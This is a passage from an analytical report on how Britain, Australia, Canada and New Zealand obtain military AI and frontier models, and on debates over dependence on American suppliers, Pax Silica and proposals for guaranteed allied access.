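Asgard is less dependent on one supplier. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will develop its decision software over four years, including the American firms Anduril and Oracle, Germany's Helsing and Britain's QinetiQ and BT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. The ministry has committed more than £1 billion to the programme but has not disclosed how much each company will get. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which Knighton launched in the same speech, is also meant to bring in domestic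 suppliers. Its first partners include Rowden, a British engineering company, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The taskforce has exemptions from the usual financial controls, and one of its first jobs is to introduce AI agents for planning in the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which commands British operations overseas. Britain also plans a sovereign model.

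In April 2026 the British defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that officials may use approved tools, such as large language models, to draft policy and legislation, but he did not name the tools (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). Three months earlier an MP had asked him how adding Grok to American military networks might affect joint operations. Pollard answered that how the Pentagon manages technology in its own systems is "a matter for them" (Parallel Parliament, *Military Intelligence*, 2026). British officers in those operations will still receive reports that Americans wrote with Grok's help.

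### Australia

Australia's largest project is a Top Secret cloud that Amazon Web Services is building for the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The government announced it in July 2024, and the service should start in 2027. It will cost at least A$2 billion over ten years, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*. The Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud* explains that the ten agencies of the intelligence community will use it to share their most sensitive material with each other. The defence forces will use it too. Brookes's *AWS to build govt's $2bn Top Secret cloud* notes that Amazon's main rival withdrew from the project in 2022.

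The cloud's computers will be in Australia. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the cloud would make it easier for Australian forces to work with American ones, and Rachel Noble, then ASD's director, said the agency would use more AI to analyse its data there, according to Reuters' *Australia spy agency moves intelligence data to cloud in Amazon deal* (2024). Australia and Britain are also developing military AI with the United States under AUKUS, the three countries' security pact.

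Nott (2025), in *Australia’s top-secret AUKUS cloud may hand our data over to the U.S*, objects that Amazon remains subject to the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets courts order a company to hand over data it controls, even data stored abroad. She adds that the United States might be able to see who uses the system and when, even without a court order. How serious this is depends mainly on who holds the encryption keys and whether Amazon's staff can read anything, neither of which outsiders can check. If ASD alone holds the keys, an American court order would produce very little of the content, but the United States might still be able to see usage records.

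In December 2025 the defence department also signed a multi-year agreement with Google for an air-gapped cloud (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). The agreement is a standing offer, which sets the terms for any later orders, so it is weak evidence of how much the forces have bought. The department expects the technology to improve cooperation with international partners.

Australia does not get frontier models through any of these clouds today. In June 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to organisations in 15 more countries. It has not released the model to the public because of its hacking ability. ASD welcomed the inclusion of the Australian government and Australian companies, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. The Financial Times's incomplete list of the countries did not include Canada or New Zealand.

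ASD's director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry in September that the agency had "the most advanced frontier models available" and that this access was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States" (Information Age, *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia*, 2026). Australia has therefore got further than most allies in obtaining the models, but its form of access is the easiest to withdraw.

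The defence department has no such arrangement of its own. It relies on ASD to broker access to frontier models, according to iTnews' *Defence declares "absolute acceleration" in its AI adoption*. Chris Crozier, the department's chief AI and information officer, called the models' best capabilities essential to national sovereignty. But he had told the September inquiry that the forces cannot depend on technology based offshore, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". He wants all the computing, software, data and decision-making to be in Australia.

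Crozier proposes concentrating on open-weight models inside a good "harness", the software that connects a model to an organisation's systems and data. If a mechanic asks which trucks need new brakes before an exercise, the harness looks up the service records and the exercise dates, gives them to the model and checks that every truck in its answer exists. Because the harness does much of the work, a less capable model may be good enough. This is a sensible policy for maintenance and paperwork, but it is less convincing for finding unknown flaws in software, where the model has to do the hard part itself. That is probably why Australia sought Mythos for that job.

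Marles tried to improve Australia's position in person. Around the start of September 2026 he met OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang in San Francisco, then Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, in Washington. At a press conference there he spoke of economic and national security benefits and a timescale of months, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Doorstop, Washington DC* (2026). The first question was where the data centres would go. Defence Connect's *Australia to step up artificial intelligence integration across military, energy* concluded from the same event that AI could spread to every part of the military.

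The companies want land and electricity, and Australia wants influence in return. Marles said before the trip that he was in a hurry to offer Anthropic a second home, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *The Australian Defence Minister’s AI Bonanza Is All About US Sovereignty* (2026), a hostile commentary on the visit. It objects that American companies would still own and control everything in the buildings. Bradshaw makes a narrower case that hosting models in Australia would protect ASD if the connection to the United States failed, and that training them there could give the government early access for testing. Copyright law currently prevents companies from training on Australian material.

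Each argument is right about a different danger. A copy of the model in Sydney would keep working if somebody cut a cable across the Pacific. It would not have helped in June, because the Commerce Department's letter restricted who could use Anthropic's models, wherever the servers were. To keep access under an order like that, Australia would need a copy it could legally and technically keep running without Anthropic.

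### Canada

Canada's defence department has had an AI strategy since 2024, but two broader documents from 2026 matter more for what the forces will buy. Under the Defence Industrial Strategy of February, the government is to build at home where Canada is strong or its sovereignty is at stake, and otherwise work with allies or buy off the shelf. The target is for Canadian firms to win 70 per cent of defence purchases within ten years, according to Mondaq's *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy*. In October, a national security strategy extended the same preference to emerging technologies and proposed more AI and secure cloud computing for intelligence. It also promised a larger Canadian contribution to the Five Eyes, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new national security strategy puts tech front and centre*.

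The main beneficiary is Cohere, a Toronto company that former Google researchers founded in 2019. It makes language models for businesses and governments that want to keep control of their data. On the day of the security strategy, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government would buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion, alongside private investors including Nvidia. In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters and legal seat in Canada, spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing there by 2030 and create at least 1,000 technical jobs. The government will pay in stages and check progress, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). None of the published conditions reserves anything for the armed forces.

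Cohere's defence business includes both contracts and exploratory agreements. It has a contract with the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's counterpart to ASD, according to The Logic. The clearest military use is in the navy. In October 2026 Thales, the French defence group, announced that its Canadian subsidiary and Cohere would use AI agents to help support Canada's Arctic patrol vessels and new supply ships. The agents will handle routine administration and coordinate maintenance tasks under human supervision. They can also run on a ship with no outside connection, which is the form of access that gives an ally the most control, and the crew can question the system without any data leaving the vessel.

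Maintenance paperwork does not need a frontier model, however, and the companies have not announced anything that would test Cohere against Claude or GPT on intelligence analysis or planning. They also have not given a classification level for the naval work. *Ottawa signs deal to use Cohere's tech for its internal AI assistant* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the deal, Cohere's first publicly disclosed federal contract, was small and civilian.

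The other agreements are at an earlier stage. Calian, an Ottawa company that trains military staff, will evaluate Cohere's agent platform, North, in controlled defence settings, with mission planning among the possible uses (Calian, 2026). Sweden's Saab signed a memorandum to explore adding Cohere's models to its GlobalEye surveillance aircraft, which Canada has since chosen to buy. Cohere also has agreements with both finalists for Canada's next submarines, Germany's TKMS and South Korea's Hanwha, so it may have a role whichever wins (BetaKit, *Cohere teams up with Swedish defence firm Saab*). Hemmadi calls Cohere an AI of choice for companies trying to sell to the Canadian forces. Choosing Cohere is an easy way for a foreign bidder to look Canadian, so the number of partnerships is weak evidence of how good the models are.

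Cohere also has ties to the United States. Its earlier investors include Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce, it has a second headquarters in San Francisco, and it works with Second Front Systems, an American company with Pentagon contracts. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Cohere signed a merger agreement with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval. Daniel Perry of the Council of Canadian Innovators, an industry lobby group, warned after the security strategy came out that if others own the technology, "Canada's dependence has simply moved onshore". The government's stake and its conditions on Cohere's headquarters partly address that worry, but they do not cover the chips, which will almost certainly still be American.

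Much less is publicly known about American models inside Canada's forces. Canadian officers in NATO posts can work with MSS NATO, and Canada was among the first allies to which Meta offered Llama. Beyond that, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the forces lack American frontier models or do not discuss them.

### New Zealand

New Zealand's forces are by far the smallest of the four, with fewer than 10,000 full-time military personnel. Their use of AI is easy to describe because the country's freedom of information law has required its disclosure. In February 2024 the New Zealand Defence Force (2024) had no licences for generative AI. By December 2025 it had approved one tool for everybody, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which was still the only one in May 2026. The New Zealand Ministry of Defence, a separate civilian body that makes policy and runs large purchases, approves the same tool for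 its staff.

The New Zealand Defence Force got Copilot Chat with its Microsoft 365 licence. The tool runs American language models on Microsoft's computers and draws on public web pages and any files the user uploads. It cannot search the force's own documents, so a soldier who asks it about a classified subject gets an answer based on public information or a guess, according to the risk assessment released by the New Zealand Defence Force (2026). The reviewers rated the risk low to moderate and asked for clearer rules and training, but did not clear the tool for classified work.

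The assessment acknowledges that it relies largely on what Microsoft publishes about its own product, and that the force's installation might be set up differently. A small force can seldom do much better, because it has neither a testing institute like Britain's nor the bargaining power to make a supplier open its systems for inspection.

Researchers have a longer list of tools for restricted use in processing data, interpreting sensor readings and modelling. It includes ChatGPT, OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, GitHub Copilot for programming and Meta's Llama 2. Several tools on the list are old by 2026 standards, and none comes from a New Zealand company.

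The New Zealand Defence Force runs much of its computing on Azure under a government-wide contract. An internal privacy review from 2023 warned that data might become inaccessible if an offshore server restricted access after a technical failure or "loss of control". The force released that review but withheld its papers on data sovereignty and security in full, so outsiders cannot tell what protection it has arranged. New Zealand depends on its partners for AI at the secret level. They send it finished intelligence, some of which a model may have helped to write, and they would have to give it access to their classified systems if it wanted to use such models directly.

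### Meta's offer of Llama

Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand can use Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, without a shared classified network or a contract for a hosted service. Meta's ordinary terms prohibited military use, but in late 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, and soon extended it to the other Five Eyes countries. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union, as Kaplan announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*.

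Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, explained that Llama suits secret work because a government can copy it onto its own classified computers, adjust it with its own secret data and run it on a device in the field, without sending anything to an outside AI company. He also listed about twenty companies that would help, including Palantir, Amazon Web Services and Lockheed Martin. An ally with no AI engineers could therefore get Llama inside one of these companies' products, though it would then depend on a supplier again. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consult the US government before adding more countries, so Washington has influence over which ones get permission.

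There is little public evidence of what the allies have done with Meta's offer. SHAPE gives Meta's models as an example of what MSS NATO can run. New Zealand's research list includes Llama 2, but Meta published that version in 2023, before it made the offer. Crozier's preference for open-weight models would fit Llama, but he spoke of a good open model in general and did not choose Meta's. British ministers and officers left Llama out of their June memo and asked for frontier models instead.

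This might understate the use, because a force that downloads a model has no reason to announce it. But more likely the permission mattered less than Meta hoped, because allies that want the most capable models want those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Bradshaw told the inquiry that OpenAI and Anthropic are "several leagues ahead" of their competitors.

### The four countries compared

| Country | The model | A platform with models inside | The output | Know-how and test results |
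|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Unnamed language models for office work and specialised ones in Asgard; frontier models at all classifications were still an aim in June 2026 | Palantir, across classifications, until March 2029; the models inside are undisclosed | American intelligence and planning material; Google's isolated cloud should make the exchange easier | A state institute that tests models, which the ministry wants to use for its own checks |
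| Australia | Frontier models through ASD, over a connection to the United States; open-weight models for most defence uses | Nothing public on the scale of Britain's Palantir contract | Shared intelligence, with a Top Secret cloud designed for work with the Americans from 2027 | ASD learns about AI misbehaviour largely from the press and voluntary talks |
| Canada | Cohere's models, including on ships without a connection; American models largely undisclosed | Cohere's North, under evaluation; MSS NATO for officers in alliance posts | Shared intelligence, to which the government plans to contribute more | Cohere works with Canada's own AI safety institute |
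| New Zealand | Copilot Chat for everyone; ChatGPT, Llama 2 and others for research only | None approved for general use | Shared intelligence; how much of it comes from AI is unknown | A risk assessment based largely on Microsoft's own publications |

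## The view that allies should adopt American systems under American lead

Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand each have a different mix of American and domestic AI. Officials in the Trump administration want allies to rely mostly on American systems. They argue that an ally gets capable AI sooner, and fights better beside American forces, if it buys what the Pentagon already uses and takes American advice on how to use it. No official has made the whole argument in one place, and its parts are spread across speeches, two policy documents and a series of supply-chain agreements.

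### The argument and its premises

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the plainest statement of this view at a cybersecurity conference in Washington on 8 September 2026. "What we're seeing from our allies and partners is they are behind," he said, according to MeriTalk's *DOD’s AI Push Faces Data, Technology, and Policy Barriers*. He attributed this to their lack of American resources, experience and scale. In November the Pentagon renamed his office the Super Intelligence Office, after the administration's new term for AI, but kept its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

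Stanley offered allies advice. He said his office had wasted a lot of time and money on mistakes and could now tell its partners, "Do not learn that lesson. Go this way instead." He said he already saw results with the Five Eyes, several NATO members and several Asian allies. He does not name a country, a result or a mistake in the published remarks, so it is hard to judge how much the help is worth. Some of the advice might concern data, since he complained elsewhere in the speech that much of the Pentagon's data sits in ageing systems that modern software cannot query and is labelled too poorly for a machine to use. A navy about to buy AI for ship maintenance, for example, would save money by sorting out its repair records first.

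Some press reports went further than Stanley's words. AInauten's *US allies lack resources to keep pace on AI*, an aggregator's copy of what is probably the Guardian's report, reports him as saying that allies cannot keep pace. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026) adds that they are unlikely to catch up soon. In the quotations, he compared the two sides as they stood in September and made no forecast about the allies.

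The argument depends on allies being able to buy frontier models only from American companies, and the administration has good grounds for believing this. Australia's Abigail Bradshaw, who is not selling an American product, agrees. Two weeks after the conference, Stanley said in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, "The U.S. tech sector is ahead. It's going to stay ahead."

Differences in budget explain less of the gap than they appear to. The Next Web says no European defence ministry has an AI budget on the scale of the roughly $800 million that the Pentagon committed to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. But Britain's contracts with Google and Palantir alone come to £640 million, which is more than $800 million. The comparison is rough, since Britain is buying cloud services and a platform, and the Pentagon spends far more on AI than those four contracts. Still, a ministry with £640 million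 to spend had no British frontier company to spend it on. That strengthens the American case, because a bigger allied budget would not produce such a company quickly.

American experience is a weaker argument for this view. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, has written that American forces hold data from two decades of operations "that no other military can replicate". That is true, but Ukraine has data from a large war against Russia, the kind of war NATO's planners mostly prepare for. The Next Web points out that Ukraine has done well with cheap autonomous systems that it changes every few weeks, on a fraction of the Five Eyes' resources. On drones, at least, allies may have more to learn from Ukraine than from the United States.

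The strongest argument is that forces with common systems can fight together more easily. Two headquarters that see the same map do not need liaison officers to copy positions between them. The German Marshall Fund (2026) warned in July that the push for sovereignty and differing rules for military AI could split allied defence technology into silos. It partly blames Washington, which has moved away from an international blueprint for responsible military AI. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a report on AI decision support for coalition commanders, finds real benefits but concludes that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Buying the same software therefore addresses only the smaller obstacle, and British and American officers who both use Maven can still be unable to show each other a document.

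Common standards could give allies some of the interoperability that shared American systems would. Allied armies carry rifles from different makers that fire the same NATO cartridge, and software from different makers can exchange data if everyone agrees on the format. At their Ankara summit in July 2026, the allies pledged to make their drones, AI models and planned "warfighting cloud" interoperable. *NATO's digital arsenal*, from the European think tank ECFR, accepts that NATO needs shared standards but warns that if they rest on American software, interoperability comes "at the price of dependence". Defenders of the American approach can answer that 32 governments may take years to agree on a standard, while AI models change every few months. MSS NATO went from contract to full delivery in under 15 months.

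Scale, an American AI company, proposes a compromise in which each country runs its own systems and connects them to the others. It promises that allies can, "without surrendering national control", share the AI in software that helps commanders make decisions. Scale has an obvious interest in saying so, but the idea is sound if each country actually runs its own copy.

In January 2026, Hegseth argued for speed in the Pentagon's AI strategy, a six-page memo (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of using a model that does not reliably behave as intended. He told the department to put new models into service within 30 days of their public release. In the same memo, he ordered the "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets the Pentagon use a model for anything the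 law permits.

If that is right, an ally that spends five years developing its own system has made the bigger mistake. But Hegseth was deciding which risks American forces should take. An ally that adopts the same models on the same timetable takes on those risks too, and should decide for itself whether to accept them. The Pentagon has also struggled to keep to the timetable. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil almost eight months after the memo, and the classified networks are further behind, so an ally would have to wait behind American forces.

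### What the American documents give to allies

Hegseth's January strategy mentions allies in one sentence, which says the department would "leverage the access, capabilities, investments, and insights of America's allies and partners" in support of "our shared objectives". The sentence comes in a passage about the means of carrying out the strategy, right after the Pentagon's own programme funds and the money from Congress, so allies appear as one more resource. "Access" could mean bases, data or markets, and Hegseth did not explain which.

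In that sentence, Hegseth offers allies nothing in return. GenAI.mil, which he wanted at every classification level, was for the department's own three million people. The omission may not mean much, because the memo is an internal order to American commanders, and such orders seldom contain promises to foreigners. Stanley's office is evidently doing more for allies than Hegseth told it to.

Another of Hegseth's orders could help allies. He told programme managers to buy AI systems with documented interfaces, so that another company can connect its product without the original contractor's help. If an ally received the documentation along with the system, it could attach a model of its choice, much as European companies attach their tools to Maven. He did not say whether foreign buyers would get the documentation.

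President Trump signed a broader directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It directs the "national security enterprise" to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to its staff "without delay". The memorandum's definition of that enterprise covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other American agencies with a national security role. It does not cover allied forces, including those of the other Five Eyes countries. The exchanges that Trump ordered for sharing data and models between secure networks do not include allied forces either.

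Allies come up once, in a paragraph about foreign threats. The intelligence agencies are to study foreign AI technology, its uses and the policies that govern it, wherever these threaten American security or competitiveness. The State Department must then write a strategy for engaging allies and sharing the findings "as appropriate". An ally might therefore learn what the agencies know about Chinese AI, which would be valuable, but it would not get a model. The paragraph is also not limited to adversaries, so a literal reading could count an allied government's AI regulation as a threat to American competitiveness, although the drafters almost certainly had China in mind.

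The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system "that our men and women depend on", or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, words the rule more broadly, applying it to any entity, "commercial or otherwise".

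Allies may still benefit indirectly, because a company that builds the Pentagon a system without a remote switch may well sell the same system abroad, but the rule does not require it to. The memorandum covers only companies and adversaries, so it does not restrain the American government, which in June cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

### What Washington asks in return

The administration wants allies to buy American technology. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told an AI summit in India in February 2026 that partners could gain "real AI sovereignty" with American technology, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). His export programme would connect a partner's leading AI companies to American chips, clouds and models, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*.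 The programme also offers finance through bodies such as the World Bank and the US Export-Import Bank, and volunteers from a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps to help with public services.

This programme is mostly civilian, but a country whose government already runs on an American cloud will find an American military system easier to install and a rival one harder. NYU DRI's *Building Trusted AI Ecosystems* argues that the United States keeps its technological edge by getting allies, especially in Europe, to adopt "trusted, secure tech stacks". A stack is the whole set of chips, data centres, models and applications.

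Washington also wants help securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres, through the State Department's Pax Silica initiative. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it on 12 December 2025 with Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The EU signed on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By Bean's count in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group by then had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

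The partners have things the United States needs. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in a Hong Kong newspaper, lists Japan's chipmaking equipment, South Korea's memory chips and Australia's minerals. It cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. So the relationship is less one-sided than Stanley's speech suggests, at least for allies with mines or a chip industry.

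Pax Silica's membership does not match the military alliances. Canada and New Zealand, both in the Five Eyes, were missing from the member list published in June in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026), while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are members. Bean reports criticism that the group is non-binding, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada, though he still thinks it is the best placed of its kind. The omission is awkward for Canada because its forces depend on American intelligence as much as Britain's do.

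At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. It commits them to "pro-innovation" regulation, cooperation on chips and exploring joint exports of AI stacks, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). On 15 November, ten members, including Britain and Australia, signed a further declaration in San Francisco, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They agreed that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared task, and proposed five working groups on policy, adoption in key sectors, supply chains, security hubs and AI security.

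None of the five groups is specifically about military use or access to frontier models, although the group on adoption could take up either. On access, the signatories only recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". Allies that sign therefore commit to protecting the supply chain without being promised access to the models it supports.

The third request is that allies adopt AI that Washington trusts. Around the Ankara summit, a State Department spokesperson said that every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities". The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* asks who grants that trust. The San Francisco signatories defined "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" at length but left "trusted" undefined. In practice it probably means "not Chinese", and a European model could well qualify, since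 NATO's Maven can already run Mistral's models. But if Washington decides case by case, ministries cannot know in advance whether it will object to a European purchase.

The State Department has been more explicit about China. A leaked letter warned the 35 signatories that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, according to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026). So far Washington does not seem to have enforced this. The Standard reported in November that Kazakhstan belonged to both Pax Silica and China's rival organisation, and that Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with Beijing days after signing in San Francisco. An ally can apparently accept American leadership on military AI and still talk to China about safety.

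### Whether this makes allies customers

Critics object that an ally in this position is merely a customer that chooses among products Americans designed for their own forces and has no say when the seller changes them. The Next Web makes a similar point about Stanley's offer of advice, arguing that countries that learn from the Pentagon how to build military AI are likely to end up with the same suppliers and technical choices. His remarks also strengthened the case for buying American just as European governments were starting their largest defence programmes since the Cold War. The first purchase makes the next one harder to refuse, as Britain found with Palantir.

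Critics can make their strongest point by quoting Helberg. New India Abroad reports that he told a congressional committee the question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". When India joined Pax Silica, he presented it as a refusal of "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*). He meant dependency on China, but a European minister could ask the same question about depending on the United States.

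Joining Pax Silica has brought allies few benefits so far. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* noted that the EU and several European governments joined while Washington was restricting their access to frontier models. Helberg defended the curbs as brief and meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

Defenders of the American approach can reply that allies are better off buying American systems than going without them. Kratsios takes essentially this view of sovereignty, holding that a country is sovereign if it can use the best AI for its own purposes, whoever built it. The reply is convincing where the ally runs the system itself, as NATO does with Maven. It is much less convincing for Australia's intelligence agency, which reaches its frontier models through a connection to the United States.

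A better reply is that the Pentagon is a customer too. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the American government as among the largest customers of a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Washington manages that dependence by buying from several rival companies, testing the models itself and writing a ban on kill switches into its contracts. An ally could do the same by buying from two American companies instead of one, testing the models itself and refusing any contract that lets the supplier switch the system off.

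The ally would still lack the American government's legal authority over the suppliers. If Anthropic promised Denmark never to withdraw a model, and the Commerce Department then ordered it to stop supplying foreigners, the company would have to break its promise. The contract could provide for compensation, but it could not bind the American government.

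## The view that allies should be partners with guaranteed access

Some analysts want the US government to guarantee allies access to American frontier models, because an American company cannot promise access that its government may forbid. They accept that allies will depend on these models for years. But allies have things the United States needs, such as minerals, electricity and military data, and these analysts want to trade them for firm terms before access is next cut off. Most of the detailed proposals concern Australia.

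### "Managed dependence"

Hannah Merchant's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, contains the fullest plan. Merchant starts from competition between states, in which a model that does a task well enough may still be too weak if an opponent has a better one. For example, an attacker who searches a power company's software with this year's best model may find flaws that defenders using last year's model miss.

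Only the United States and China make frontier models. In 2024 the two countries released 73 leading models and the rest of the world released 13. Merchant rules out China on security grounds, so Australia will depend on the United States whatever it does, and can influence only the terms of that dependence. She calls even a copy of a model on Australian computers a "depreciating asset", because every new version needs a new transfer.

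Merchant rejects building an Australian frontier model mainly because of the cost. The most detailed Australian proposal would spend up to A$5 billion over five years on government-owned "AI factories". She cites an estimate that frontier development costs about US$500 billion, well over a hundred times as much. An earlier United States Studies Centre article gives a figure of just over US$1 billion by 2027, but that is for training a single model. The larger figure is rough, but it is closer to what Australia would have to spend, since a country that trained one frontier model would soon have to train the next.

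Merchant adds that a weaker Australian model would be of little use. It would be too far behind to replace the best models if Washington restricted them, and would cost more than importing them if Washington didn't. This argument is convincing for cyber defence, but less so for routine jobs such as truck maintenance. She also considers Australian-owned data centres too expensive to meet all the country's needs, and their chips would still be American.

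Australia should therefore seek unrestricted access to the most capable models, equal to what Americans get at home, and a reliable supply of American-run computing inside Australia for sensitive work. Parity alone would not guarantee access. During the June cut-off, neither Australians nor Americans had access to Fable 5.

Merchant wants Australia to negotiate with three parties at once:

- **The American government.** In October 2025 the two countries agreed to develop a Technology Prosperity Deal, a type of agreement that Britain, Japan and South Korea already have. Merchant wants it to exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models, as AUKUS already exempts much defence trade. She also wants it kept apart from other disputes, because Washington tied the British deal to unrelated trade issues and could suspend it as a punishment.
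- **The AI companies.** Australia has a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on safety, economic data and infrastructure planning. Britain has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that also cover using AI in government. Merchant wants Australia to go further and secure prompt access to new releases, models on classified computers and fair treatment for Australian businesses.
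- **The cloud companies.** Australia controls planning approvals and connections to the grid. It could grant them in return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price.

An exemption from export controls would help Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, more than the Australian public. To apply an exemption in June, Anthropic would have needed to tell Australians from other foreigners among the general public, and it had no way to do so. ASD is a single customer with vetted staff, so a company could keep serving it with little difficulty.

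### What Australia could offer

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, published a similar argument in *The Strategist* after the June controls. *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* argues that Australia should use its abundant land, renewable energy, political stability and distance from threats such as Iranian missiles to attract data centres that train models, "so that the Americans need us as much as we need them". It also recommends reminding Washington of the alliance, AUKUS and the Five Eyes, and pointing out that training models in Australia would relieve the strained American power grid. The main obstacle, again, is Australian copyright law.

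Merchant applies a stricter test, under which such assets give Australia bargaining power only if they are essential to AI, hard to replace and scarce. She writes that "none of these assets currently deliver the leverage Australia needs", though she thinks investment could change that.

Minerals come closest. Because of China's hold on refining, Merchant counts only supply from outside China, and only the processed material that factories can use. These are her projections of Australia's share:

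| Processed mineral | Main use in AI hardware | Australia's share of supply outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Neodymium and praseodymium | Magnets | About 68 per cent in 2030 |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Magnets | About 40 per cent in 2030, among suppliers with published figures |
| Gallium | Chips | About 32 per cent in 2028–29, or 55 per cent with a second refinery |
| Lithium | Batteries | About 14 per cent in 2030 |

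Merchant considers only neodymium and praseodymium scarce enough to bargain with. Even the production figure for these two assumes that every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity, which is unlikely for a whole industry. It also includes production that Australians own or supply abroad.

Australia is not yet hard to replace as a site for data centres. American cloud companies have disclosed plans to invest US$16.5 billion there, compared with US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$36.2 billion in India. Merchant thinks Australia should offer to host the training of frontier models, which requires more trust than running finished ones. A company would then have hardware on Australian soil that it could not easily move. The offer would meet a need, because in Virginia, where many American data centres are, the wait to connect a new one to the grid is four to seven years.

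The last asset she identifies is model testing. Australia's AI safety institute has only A$7.5 million a year, against the equivalent of A$132 million for Britain's, so she wants it to concentrate on national security. It could draw on ASD's hacking expertise and lead joint Five Eyes tests of adversaries' models. She admits that the United States could do this work itself, or that another partner could take it on first.

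### Opening the Genesis Mission to AUKUS

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, an AI governance researcher, wants allies to get access to American computers instead of American models. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, joins the Energy Department's supercomputers into a platform for AI research. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA. All 24 are American, according to Sofi's *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs* (2026). The executive order sets out detailed arrangements for American companies but mentions international collaboration only vaguely, "to the extent appropriate".

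Sofi thinks this undermines the part of AUKUS that covers advanced technology, such as quantum computing, autonomous vehicles and military AI. Australia and Britain fund research in these fields but lack computers on the American scale. Britain plans a comparable machine for 2027, and Australia's Top Secret cloud from Amazon is due the same year, but Sofi argues that neither is a substitute for a shared system designed for joint defence research.

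He would offer allies the Cooperative Research and Development Agreements that the executive order already provides for American industry. This established type of contract lets a federal laboratory work with an outside partner and settles who owns the results. Allied projects in agreed fields would get advance approval, officials would consider exploratory research case by case, and Congress would hear about very large allocations.

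Suppose the Australian navy wants a model that recognises submarines by sound. Under Sofi's scheme, its researchers would bring their own recordings and train the model on an American supercomputer. Australia would own the model and decide who else could have it, and technical safeguards would stop the Americans from using it without permission.

In return, the United States would not have to duplicate allied research or do without it. Sofi is convincing here, since nobody else can supply Australian sonar recordings. He is less convincing about the need for such large machines, because he does not say how much computing any allied project requires. A sonar model would probably need far less than a frontier language model.

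The scheme would not give allies full control either. Sofi says the models would fall under the same American export rules as other jointly developed weapons technology, with limits on passing them to third countries. If Australia wanted to share its sonar model with Japan, it might need American permission. His agreements would also contain termination clauses that would let Washington end access.

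Sofi concedes other obstacles, including duplicate security vetting, American political interference in research and the burden of export rules on small companies. Australian quantum firms such as Q-CTRL and Diraq might have to separate their work for banks from their work for armed forces. He does not expect the administration to offer any of this voluntarily, so he asks Congress to require it.

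### What governments have agreed

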